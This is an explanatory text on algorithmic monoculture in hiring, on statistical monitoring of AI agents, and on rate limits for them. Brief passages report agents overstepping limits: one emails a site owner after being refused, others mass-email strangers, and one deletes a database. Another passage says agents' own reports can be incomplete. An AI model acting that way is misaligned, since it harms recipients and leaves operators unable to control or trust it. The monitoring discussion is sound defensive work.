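Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same four employers, and every employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, about 62 people get four rejections. If all four use the same system with the same criteria, 500 people get four rejections and the other 500 get none. The employers send 2,000 rejections either way, and no employer could tell from its own records which situation it was in. As in the earlier variance formula, correlation makes extreme results more common.

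Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan defined algorithmic monoculture in 2021 as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the term to include similar systems, such as those trained on the same data. Systemic rejection occurs when every organisation a person applies to rejects them. It can happen without a monoculture, and it is sometimes justified, as when someone who has not passed the bar exam applies only for jobs as a lawyer.

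Many employers use the same vendor. In May 2023, more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used HireVue's algorithms. A vendor can train a separate model for each client, so a shared vendor does not guarantee identical decisions. In the 2022 paper's experiments, models trained on the same data failed the same people more often than their individual error rates would predict. Using the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how it was adapted.

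### Why employers might choose the same algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan's original argument was about harm to employers. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, restate it with two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own method or use a public algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. The firms' own methods make independent errors.

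Suppose two firms are each hiring one person, and each can use either a public algorithm or its own, less accurate method. Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both use it. But the two people they hire can be worse on average than if both firms had used their own methods. If the algorithm underrates an excellent candidate, both firms pass her over, whereas a second firm using its own method might have spotted her. A small gain in accuracy may not make up for losing that second opinion.

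Neither firm can solve the problem alone, because going back to its own method would worsen its hire. If the public algorithm were nearly perfect, both firms would still be better off using it. Sensible choices by each employer can therefore leave them all worse off, though not in every case.

### Repeated rejection in the pymetrics records

Most studies of hiring cover a single employer, so they can't show what happens when a rejected applicant tries elsewhere. The records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with games, cover the same people across many employers. More than 500,000 people in those records applied for more than one position.

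Occasionally, two employers used the same model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served positions at different companies. Anyone who applied to both companies for those positions would have received the same score twice, but few people applied to both. Usually the models differed but used the same information about an applicant, because pymetrics kept each applicant's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days.

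Ten per cent of people who applied for four positions received no recommendation, compared with 4 per cent of those who applied for exactly ten. Only 522 people were in the second group, so 4 per cent is about 21 people.

Some people would be rejected everywhere even if the models' decisions were unrelated. To estimate how many, Bommasani and colleagues multiplied together the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied for, then averaged the results over all applicants with the same number of applications. They used each position's own rate instead of the overall average of 42 per cent because rejection rates differ between positions. Suppose half of all applicants apply for two jobs that each reject 80 per cent of applicants, and the other half apply for two that each reject 20 per cent. If the decisions are unrelated, 64 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second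 will be rejected twice, which is 34 per cent of all applicants. Multiplying the average rejection rate of 50 per cent by itself would give only 25 per cent.

Whatever the number of applications, the observed rate of systemic rejection was higher than this baseline by far more than chance could explain. The rate fell as people applied for more positions, but more slowly than it would have if the decisions had been independent.

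The researchers ran the same check on the fictitious applications from the study by Kline, Rose and Walters, and the baseline predicted the results well. Among applicants with two applications, for example, it predicted that 57.7 per cent would get no callback, and 58.2 per cent got none. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics records may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

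This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, which left employers few differences in quality to agree on. Real applicants differ in ability, so competent recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same weak ones. Nobody measured how well the pymetrics applicants would have done the jobs, so the records show that rejections clustered on certain people but not how many were mistakes.

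The team also examined whether rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere. At their request, pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models.

Applicants don't apply for 495 jobs, so a more realistic simulation had each one apply to a random selection of models that had assessed people with overlapping job searches. It took 25 applications each to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Even then, a recommendation only put the application in front of a recruiter.

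### Different models with the same errors

An employer that wants an independent judgement could choose a model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent it would be. The study used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
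|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

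Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and two good models may both choose the most plausible one. This would explain some of the agreement without any shared training, but it would not help an applicant whose résumé misleads every good model.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with 20 language models from five companies, 60 real résumés and 30 real job descriptions. In each simulated market, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people independently at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75 per cent would have got none.

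The results changed when the researchers gave each of 30 firms one job to fill and let applicants choose between offers. The number of jobs was now fixed, so half of the 60 applicants ended up without one whichever models the firms used. Those who got jobs were happiest when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants received many offers and could take the one they liked best.

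A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one. When all firms used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely. This helps people who lack the time to apply everywhere, but it hurts anyone the model undervalues, because their main remedy is to keep applying to other employers.

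The firms hired the best people when they used each company's latest model, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did. An employer that picked a weaker model for variety might therefore hire worse people. These results come from a simulation with a small set of résumés, and its newest models date from late 2024.

### Age and exclusion in ten open models

Bone and colleagues examined which candidates were rejected by several models. They used the same ten openly available models as in their callback tests. In each of 760 pairs of synthetic candidates, spread over 76 occupations, they changed one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age. Each model chose between the two candidates in each pair 20 times, with the order reversed in half of the runs.

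The researchers counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person in fewer than half of the runs. The exclusion rate was 5.6 per cent for the base versions of the models and 17.3 per cent for the finished versions. If each model had favoured one of the two candidates at random, the rate would have been about 1 per cent. If all ten had always agreed, it would have been about 50 per cent, because one candidate in each pair has to lose.

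Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, which the finished models judge better. Employers would want this, and a candidate who loses to a better-qualified rival has not necessarily been treated unfairly.

Differences between demographic groups are harder to justify, because the researchers changed only the name and graduation year, not the qualifications. The finished models excluded 20.1 per cent of older candidates and 14.5 per cent of younger ones. Across combinations of race, gender and age, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent, compared with 2.9 to 8.3 per cent for the base models. If the age gap carried over to real hiring, an extra 5,600 of every 100,000 older applicants would be rejected by nearly every model.

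Some of the age bias may come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The research institute AllenAI publishes versions of its Olmo model from several stages of training, and the penalty for older candidates doubled during this stage, from about 5 to 10 percentage points. Olmo's ability to judge qualifications also improved most during this stage. Bone and colleagues recommend that developers create their own training examples instead of relying on the same public collections, though evidence from one model can't show that this would work.

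The percentages are not forecasts, because a candidate in this experiment lost to one particular rival, while a real applicant faces different competitors at each company. The models also saw short profiles instead of full résumés. When the researchers asked the models to rate one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rose from below 1 per cent in the base models to about 50 per cent in the finished ones. The level of exclusion depends heavily on the test, but in both versions it rose with further training and was higher for older candidates.

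### The case for a shared algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one regardless of how many algorithms the employers use. Rejection by one firm also does not mean rejection by all, because a firm moves down its list if its favourite candidates have already taken jobs elsewhere. The runner-up at the first firm may be the first choice at the next.

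Hedden and Raghavan also conclude that either a monoculture or a set of separate algorithms can be worse for a disadvantaged group, depending on which biases the algorithms have. One biased algorithm could rank every member of a group last, and 90 separate algorithms are unlikely to all do so. But separate algorithms can exclude people without ranking them last. A candidate who comes second at every firm gets no job if each firm's first choice is a different person.

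Another objection is that a shared algorithm leaves people unable to improve their chances through effort. Defenders of shared algorithms reply that a reasonable one would consider new qualifications and recent work, and that only a caricature would rank people on things they can't change. They add that the people who benefit most from sending dozens of applications are often those who already have more time and money.

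Hedden and Raghavan find the objections about information more convincing. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that several independent algorithms can together draw on more information than any one of them does alone. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared an equally accurate one. But a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate scores did slightly better than the separate algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan admit that building this combined system may be impractical, because it would require collecting all the information that the separate firms use.

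Perhaps the strongest objection to a shared algorithm, in the researchers' view, is that it may stop learning. If it undervalues a certain kind of candidate, no firm hires such people, so nobody discovers the mistake. The researchers simulated 1,000 successive choices between two options of unknown quality, with everyone choosing whatever had worked best so far. Separate groups that did not share their results identified the better option more reliably, because one group's bad luck with an option did not discourage the others from choosing it.

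The data do not refute Hedden and Raghavan's main argument about exclusion. The pymetrics records show who got past a screening stage, not who eventually found work, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that passing a screen is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. The market simulation by Kim and colleagues supports their argument, since the number of people without jobs was the same under every arrangement. But the argument depends on a fixed number of places. A lender that wrongly refuses a customer does not have to lend the money to somebody else, so a shared error in lending could reduce the total number of people served.

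The data count against Hedden and Raghavan on effort. Pymetrics came close to the arrangement they call a caricature, because an applicant who did badly in its games could not replay them for 330 days. Someone looking for work could spend most of a year unable to replace a bad result.

The findings on language models also make it less clear whether employers should all use one algorithm or many different ones. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that variety helps less when the algorithms' errors are correlated. All ten finished models tested by Bone and colleagues favoured younger candidates, so an older applicant would gain little if each employer bought a different one. The same problem could arise with AI agents built on a few families of models, although none of these studies tested agents.

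### Mobley v. Workday

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a shared algorithm could make discrimination easier to find and correct, because the outcomes can be traced to one ranking. But applicants may struggle to show that employers shared an algorithm. This is a central dispute in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California.

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers, not its software, make the hiring decisions.

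A hundred rejections prove little without knowing how selective the employers were. If each employer independently turned down 95 per cent of its applicants, fewer than one applicant in 100 would be rejected by all hundred. If each turned down 99 per cent, more than a third would be. The speed of the overnight rejection suggests that software made it, but a simple filter for a required qualification could be as fast as a biased model.

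In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning a party to whom they delegate part of their work, not an AI agent. The ruling means that the vendor of a shared system may have to answer for discrimination across many clients, where an applicant might otherwise have to sue each employer separately. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed Mobley to pursue the claim that the tools had unequal effects.

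On 16 May 2025, the judge granted preliminary certification of the age claim as a collective action, a case that others in the same position can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. The group could be enormous, since Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications in that period. Preliminary certification allows the plaintiffs to notify potential members, but it is not a ruling on whether anyone suffered discrimination, and Workday can later ask the court to break up the group.

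Workday argues that no common tool scored everyone. Employers can choose which features to use and set their own requirements, so two applicants rejected by different employers may have had little contact with the same software. In 2025, Judge Lin accepted the alleged use of Workday's AI recommendations as enough of a common policy for that early stage of the case. If the evidence shows that the tools worked very differently between employers, the applicants may have to pursue their claims separately, which few could afford to do over one lost job.

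Systemic rejection could occur even without a common tool. The pymetrics records show an excess of it, although the models usually differed between employers. That finding is about another company's product, so it doesn't establish what Workday's software did. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

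## Detecting a repeated fault across many interactions

Derek Mobley's rejections are hard to interpret without records of how the same software treated other applicants. Anyone who checks an agent's actions one at a time has the same difficulty, because each email may seem polite and each rejection plausible even when the agent is spamming or discriminating.

Checks on individual interactions are still useful. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes real-time monitoring as most suitable for breaches of clear rules, such as using a forbidden tool, leaking sensitive data or exceeding a usage cap. Because such monitoring has to produce a result immediately, it can catch only problems that are recognisable at once. The paper's example of a harder case is an agent that screens and interviews applicants, hires some and then analyses their performance. Bias in such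 an agent could become entrenched before anyone noticed.

Checks on single items can also raise false alarms because they lack context. While Jha and colleagues were setting up their study of agents' responses to errors, an agent looking for a missing file downloaded every text file from a researcher's public code. One file was a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help making a bioweapon. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

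### What to count

An operator whose agents send email can keep several running counts, each of which reveals some faults and misses others.

| Count | Fault it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per hour | A loop or a runaway campaign | Busy seasons raise it too |
| Near-duplicate messages | One template going to many people | Agents can write each message afresh |
| Distinct recipients | A support agent that has begun writing to strangers | It stays flat if one person gets many messages |
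| Messages per recipient, across all agents | Many agents choosing the same person | Some people want frequent updates |
| Share of messages that bounce | Guessed or outdated addresses | It stays low if the agent finds real addresses |
| Complaints and opt-outs | Mail that recipients did not want | Many annoyed people just delete the message |

Software can find near-duplicates by splitting each message into short runs of words and measuring how many runs two messages share. This works well on templates but poorly on the iLands emails, because each agent wrote its own pitch. Counting emails per recipient would have caught those much sooner, since fifty a week is about seven a day.

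To detect discrimination, the operator needs each group's selection rate, calculated separately for every position and every stage of the process. If the agent recruits, the operator also needs counts of whom it contacts and what it offers them. The records should include the version of the model and instructions behind each decision, so that the operator can compare results before and after a supplier's update.

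### A running total that raises an alarm

Counts are useful only if somebody can tell an unusual figure from ordinary variation. A simple rule is to investigate any hour with a count more than three standard deviations above normal. This catches sudden bursts but can miss a modest increase that lasts for days. Factories have long used cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts to catch small, lasting changes.

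Suppose a company's agents normally write to 1,000 new people an hour, with a standard deviation of 100. Each hour, the monitoring software calculates how many standard deviations the count is above 1,000 and subtracts an allowance of 0.5. It adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it would become negative. In a normal hour the allowance lowers the total, so random variation rarely builds up. The software raises an alarm when the total passes 5.

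Now suppose that a new instruction makes the agents slightly too eager:

| Hour | New people contacted | Standard deviations above normal | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,120 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1,090 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1,180 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1,060 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1,150 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1,110 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 1,170 | 1.7 | 5.3 |

The alarm goes off in the seventh hour, after the agents have written to 880 more strangers than usual. The hourly count stays well below the simple rule's limit of 1,300 throughout.

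The allowance determines which changes the chart catches fastest. The best allowance is half the size of the change one wants to detect (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*), so 0.5 suits an increase of one standard deviation. A lower threshold catches changes sooner but gives more false alarms. With a threshold of 4, the alarm in the example would have come an hour earlier. According to standard tables for a chart that watches for both increases and decreases, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every 168 observations, or once a week with hourly counts, and takes 8.4 observations on average to catch a change of one standard deviation. A threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 465 observations, or 19 days, and takes 10.4 observations on average to catch the same change.

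The simple three-deviation rule takes about 44 observations to catch the same change, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. It catches a jump of three standard deviations slightly faster than the CUSUM does, so the chapter recommends using both. The chapter also describes a variant for restarting a process after a repair, in which the total begins at half the threshold instead of zero. This cuts the average delay from 10.4 observations to 6.35 if the repair has failed, and false alarms become only slightly more frequent.

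Counting every minute instead of every hour would shorten the delay, but at the same threshold it would produce a false alarm about every eight hours. All these figures assume the operator knows the normal average and that one count does not influence the next. Email traffic rises and falls with the working day, so an operator should at least compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks.

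A threshold chosen from past data can also fail on new data. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) applied a CUSUM chart to gaps in error rates between groups of simulated patients, covering 16 diseases. The chart's false alarms and missed changes depended far more on which random set of patients it was monitoring than on the disease. A threshold tuned on one set did not work for another. The data were synthetic, but an employer that tunes its alarm on last year's applicants could have the same problem.

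### Testing for a gap as decisions arrive

If an employer runs an ordinary significance test on its selection rates every month, using all the decisions so far, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the system is fair and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten such tests is about 19 per cent. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) found in experiments with credit, census and insurance data that repeated tests without a correction produced far more false alarms than intended, in some cases more than half the time.

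Their alternative allows the employer to check after every decision. It treats the audit as a game in which an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the system favours one group:

1. Before the next decisions arrive, the software chooses a stake between −0.5 and 0.5, using only earlier decisions. A positive stake is a bet that the system favours group A.
2. It takes the next decision for one applicant from each group, and scores a selection as 1 and a rejection as 0.
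3. It multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + stake × (A's score − B's score).
4. It raises an alarm if the money reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For a 5 per cent chance, the target is $20.

With a stake of 0.2, the gambler gains 20 per cent when the system selects only the applicant from group A and loses 20 per cent when it selects only the applicant from group B. The gambler's total stays the same if both applicants get the same decision. When the two selection rates are equal, the gambler can't make money on average with any stake. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, however often anyone checks the total.

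If the selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, the gambler wins on 30 per cent of pairs, loses on 20 per cent, and takes about 300 pairs on average to reach $20. An employer that wants only a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm must wait until the gambler has $100, which takes about 460 pairs. If the gap is five points instead of ten, reaching $20 takes about 1,200 pairs. These figures assume that the software uses the best stake from the start. In practice, detection takes longer because the software has to estimate that stake from earlier decisions.

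The method also works if a fair system later becomes unfair, as might happen after a model update. Chugg and colleagues switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, and their test still detected the gap without exceeding its limit on false alarms.

An alarm shows that the selection rates differ, but not why they differ. The employer can restrict the test to applicants who meet the same job requirements, or allow a tolerance for small gaps. But a tolerance can make detection much slower, because the delay depends on how far the gap exceeds it. A ten-point gap takes at least 25 times as long to detect with an eight-point tolerance as with none.

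### How many applicants a test needs

For a single test at the end of a hiring round, an employer can calculate in advance how many applicants it needs. With groups of equal size, the number in each is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80 per cent power). For selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent, the formula gives 385, and a slightly more exact version gives about 390.

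Groups are rarely equal in size. If the smaller group makes up 4 per cent of applicants, nearly all the uncertainty comes from that group, because the larger group's selection rate is known quite precisely. The test then needs about 200 people from the smaller group, which means about 5,000 applications in total.

Few employers get 5,000 applications for one job. Positions in the pymetrics records received an average of 2,404 applications each, as Bommasani and colleagues report, and only 3.6 per cent of applicants stated that they were Black. If the smaller group made up 4 per cent of applicants, 2,404 applications would include about 96 people from that group, and the chance of detecting a ten-point gap would be about 50 per cent. An employer that receives 200 applications a month for a position would need 25 months to collect 5,000.

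A test that finds no gap may therefore be weak evidence that none exists. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can come back clean because there is no gap, because it examined the wrong features or because the group was too small, and that the result looks the same in each case. An employer can reduce this ambiguity by reporting the smallest gap that its test would probably have found. With 96 people in the smaller group, that is about 14 percentage points.

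A vendor with many clients could reach a useful sample much sooner by combining their records. It should compare the groups within each position and then combine the differences, because pooling diluted and hid gaps in the pymetrics figures.

Spam is much quicker to detect than a gap in selection rates, which may take months or years to show at a single employer. Suppose 1 per cent of a company's messages normally bounce, but an agent starts guessing addresses and the share rises to 5 per cent. By the same formula, about 280 messages from before the change and 280 from after are enough to detect the difference. The 200 sales agents in the earlier example sent 2,400 messages a minute, so they would produce the second sample in seven seconds. Most of the delay would come from waiting for other mail servers to return the bounces, and the fault could show within minutes.

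### Paired test applications

Before an agent handles any real applications, an employer can test it with pairs of invented ones that are identical except for a detail such as the name. The tester can write as many applications as necessary for the smaller group, so that group's share of the population no longer matters.

Pairing also makes each application more informative. When two different people apply, their qualifications differ as well as their groups, and this variation can obscure a small bias. In a matched pair, the qualifications are the same. The number of pairs needed is roughly:

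Pairs = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

Here d is the share of pairs in which the two applicants get different decisions, and g is the gap between the selection rates. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, it gave different decisions in 6 per cent of pairs and had a racial gap of 2.12 percentage points. Detecting that gap would take about 1,000 pairs. With unmatched applicants and selection rates near 50 per cent, it would take about 8,700 people in each group.

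Testing with pairs can be affordable. Jha and colleagues paid about $0.45 per run for their GPT-5 agents, so 1,000 pairs, at two runs each, would cost about $900. A full screening job could cost much more if it included web searches, several runs of each pair and the employer's own material in the instructions.

Outsiders can use similar methods on a system already in use if they can submit profiles to it. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a procedure for auditors who must pay for each query or have only a limited number. The auditor submits one profile at a time and, after each decision, checks whether the results so far better fit a gap within the permitted tolerance or a larger one. The audit ends when one explanation fits sufficiently better or the queries run out.

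On standard datasets, audits of systems with a gap close to the tolerance often ran out of queries before reaching a result. Access to the system's scores as well as its decisions sometimes greatly reduced the number of queries needed, but it helped little in these close cases. Pitsiorlas and colleagues did not use matched pairs, which might let such audits use fewer queries.

Paired tests reveal only the biases the tester thinks to look for. Changing a name does not reveal a penalty for career breaks, and it would have been useless with pymetrics, whose models scored candidates' results in games. An employer that has run paired tests therefore still needs to monitor real decisions.

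### Missing data and unread alerts

Many employers don't know which groups their applicants belong to. In the pymetrics records, gender was missing for 52 per cent of applicants and race for even more. If 60 per cent of applicants leave a question blank, the earlier calculation requires 12,500 applications instead of 5,000, and the applicants who answer may still not be representative. Employers can ask for the information on a separate form that the agent never receives. Analysts sometimes estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, but errors in those estimates can distort the gap they want to measure. Age is often easier to estimate because many CVs include a graduation year.

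Some operators use a second AI model to review the agent's work. Shavit and colleagues suggested this in 2023 because people may not have time to read an agent's logs, but they warned that an input that makes the agent malfunction may also make its monitor malfunction. The monitor may also share the agent's biases. All ten models that Bone and colleagues tested preferred younger candidates, so a monitor built on one of them might well approve an agent's unfair rejection of an older applicant. Using the same model for both jobs can also double the running cost, while a cheaper monitor may miss more faults. Simple counts avoid many of these problems, because software can compare selection rates without judging whether any rejection was reasonable.

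The counts have to come from records the agent does not write, such as the mail server's log or the applicant database, because agents' own reports can be as incomplete as those Jha and colleagues collected.

An accurate alarm does nothing if nobody responds, as with the 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff did not act on. People are more likely to ignore alarms when too many are false. If a chart gives one false alarm every 465 hours, an employer that runs a chart for each of 100 positions will get about five a day. Roy and colleagues note that repeated false alarms from hospital software that warns of sepsis can lead clinicians to ignore real ones. An operator with many charts should set higher thresholds and make a named person responsible for each alarm. It can also require two signals to agree, such as a rise in both volume and complaints, although this will delay some real alarms.

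### Agent identifiers and shared logs

Often no single organisation has all the records needed to detect a repeated fault. A mail provider can count the messages that reach its customers, but it may not know which came from agents. An employer has records of its own decisions but not those of other employers that rejected the same person. Chan and colleagues propose using agent identifiers and activity logs to connect such records.

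An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output. On a request to another program, it could be a line of text in the header, like the information web browsers already send. It might show only that an agent was involved, or point to one particular agent and its "agent card". The card could list the underlying model, the tools the agent can use, its goal and the people responsible for it. With such labels, a mail provider could count the messages from one operator even if they came from many accounts. Job applicants could learn which screening system had rejected them, a point that Workday and the people suing it still dispute.

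Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs. The company that runs the agent can log everything, while the provider of a tool sees only the requests to that tool. Chan and colleagues suggest combining logs to trace how a malfunction spreads between agents, and keeping them long after an agent has stopped, because some harms take a long time to appear. As a precedent, they cite the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects identifying information about large traders so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers.

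Later work supports the idea but does not show that it works in practice. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) calls on governments to support standards for identifiers and to work with developers to study agents' behaviour. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that agents, unlike human workers, can automatically produce detailed records of what they do, but that outsiders still have a limited view of them.

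The main objection to this monitoring is privacy. The logs of an agent that handles someone's email, shopping and job search reveal much about that person's life, and some business customers pay for AI services that keep no logs. Much of the monitoring in this section needs only aggregate figures, so an operator could share selection rates or message counts without sharing individual records. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each party only the detail its purpose requires. Shavit and colleagues would keep identifiers optional in many settings but let a bank, for example, require one before a transaction.

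Dishonest operators could remove or forge a simple label, and anyone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can avoid the companies that would attach one. Labels should work better for detecting faults in agents run by honest operators, who have less reason to hide and may want to hear about a problem.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. This would include an agent that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The duties for such systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027.

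From then on, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider (usually the vendor) and the deployer (usually the employer) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The provider must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, including data from deployers. A vendor that does this well could find a gap that no single client has enough applicants to detect.

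The employer must monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system's use and inform the vendor and the authorities. Unlawful discrimination can also count as a serious incident, which the vendor must report within 15 days of learning of it.

The Act allows providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when they need it to detect and correct bias, but it does not prescribe a statistical test or require employers to compare selection rates by group. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for detecting bias. An employer that received 200 applications a month and deleted its logs after six months would never have more than about 1,200 applications to examine, including about 48 from a group that makes up 4 per cent of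 applicants. To find a ten-point gap in selection rates, it would have to keep at least the decisions and the group totals for much longer.

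## Limiting how fast and how widely agents can act

An employer may need months of applications to detect a gap in selection rates, and an agent running a faulty mailing can send thousands of messages in the minutes before an alarm goes off. Operators and services can reduce the damage done in that time by setting limits in advance. A limit works even if nobody has noticed a problem, but its effect depends heavily on what it counts.

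### The token bucket

A common way to cap activity is the token bucket, in which every action uses up a permit:

1. Software adds permits to an imaginary bucket at a steady rate, r, until the bucket reaches its capacity, b.
2. When an agent tries to act, the software checks the bucket.
3. If the bucket holds a permit, the software removes it and lets the action go ahead.
4. If the bucket is empty, the software either delays the action until a new permit arrives or refuses it.

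The bucket's capacity allows short bursts, while its refill rate sets the long-run average. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on computer networks, gives the example of a bucket that starts with four permits and gains another every three milliseconds. If one packet of data arrives every millisecond, the first five get through. The sixth needs a full permit, but the bucket holds only two-thirds of one when it arrives.

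The number of actions in any period of length t can't exceed b + rt, because the bucket holds at most b permits at the start of the period and at most rt more arrive during it.

Suppose the company with 200 sales agents had given them one shared bucket with a capacity of 100 and a refill rate of 500 messages an hour. In four hours, the agents could have sent at most 100 + 4 × 500 = 2,100 messages. About half would have gone to people who had opted out, so the company would have sent at most about 1,050 unwanted messages instead of 288,000.

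The company could also have used the bucket to detect the problem early. The agents were trying to send 40 messages a second, which would have emptied it in about 2.5 seconds. If the software had raised an alarm whenever the bucket stayed empty for five minutes, the company would have known almost three hours before the complaints reached the manager.

Without such an alarm, the cap might only have delayed the harm. If the manager had still waited for the hundredth complaint, the capped agents would have sent 216,000 unwanted messages over 36 days before it arrived.

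The operator also has to decide what happens to the excess. If the software delays it, more than 570,000 messages would be waiting after four hours, and they would go out over the next 48 days unless somebody cleared the queue. Refusing it avoids the queue, but agents don't always accept a refusal. In the tests by Jha and colleagues, one agent responded to a website's rejections by emailing the site's owner. The limit therefore belongs in the mail system, where the agent can't change it, and the agent should have no other way to send mail.

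A cap also slows useful work. Half of the company's messages were legitimate, and a limit of 500 an hour would have blocked nearly all of them too. That limit would suit a firm that normally sends a few hundred messages an hour. A firm that needs to send 144,000 an hour would have to set its cap above that figure. The faulty agents would have stayed within that cap, because the misread column changed whom they wrote to but not how many messages they sent. That firm would do better to have the mail system check every address against its list of opt-outs.

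Some versions of the token bucket require more permits for large packets than for small ones. An operator could base the number of permits on risk in the same way, requiring one for an email to an existing customer and ten for an email to a stranger. If deleting a database required more permits than the bucket can hold, an agent like the one at PocketOS could not do it without someone's approval.

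### What the limit counts

If each instance instead gets its own bucket with the same rate and capacity, each of the 200 agents could send 2,100 messages in four hours. That is 420,000 in total, of which about 210,000 would be unwanted. In general, N buckets with rate r and capacity b together allow as many messages as one bucket with rate Nr and capacity Nb. If an agent can start more instances and each gets a new bucket, the total has no fixed limit.

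| Limit on | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each instance | One agent stuck in a loop | A modest fault repeated in many instances |
| Each operator | One company's runaway campaign | Agents of many operators writing to the same person |
| A whole service | A surge in total volume | Mail concentrated on a few people |
| Each recipient | Many agents choosing the same person | A huge mailing that reaches each person once |

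The iLands emails show why the last row matters. If each of the 81,000 agents on the platform's counter sent one email a day, none would exceed any plausible limit on individual agents. A cap on the whole platform would reduce the total, but dozens of the remaining emails could still go to one person. A limit of one unsolicited email per recipient per week, counted across all agents, would have spared the philosopher Jeff Sebo all but one of the roughly 40 he told Koebler he had received in a week.

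Enforcing that rule requires deduplication across agents, which iLands was still reviewing in September 2026. The platform keeps a single list of the addresses its agents have written to, which the mail system checks before sending a first message. The system has to look up the address and add it in one step. Otherwise, two agents that check at the same moment will both find that the address is not on the list.

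A per-recipient cap can block useful messages. The first agent to write uses up the week's allowance, even if it is begging for tokens and the next agent has a good reason to get in touch. A cap that counts mail from every sender is riskier, because a flood of unwanted messages could use it up and block one from a hospital. Gmail appears to have some limit like this. In an incident report, Google (2026) described a disruption on 8 April in which some senders' mail bounced with a notice that the recipient was "receiving email at a rate that prevents additional messages from being delivered".

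### The AgentMail outage

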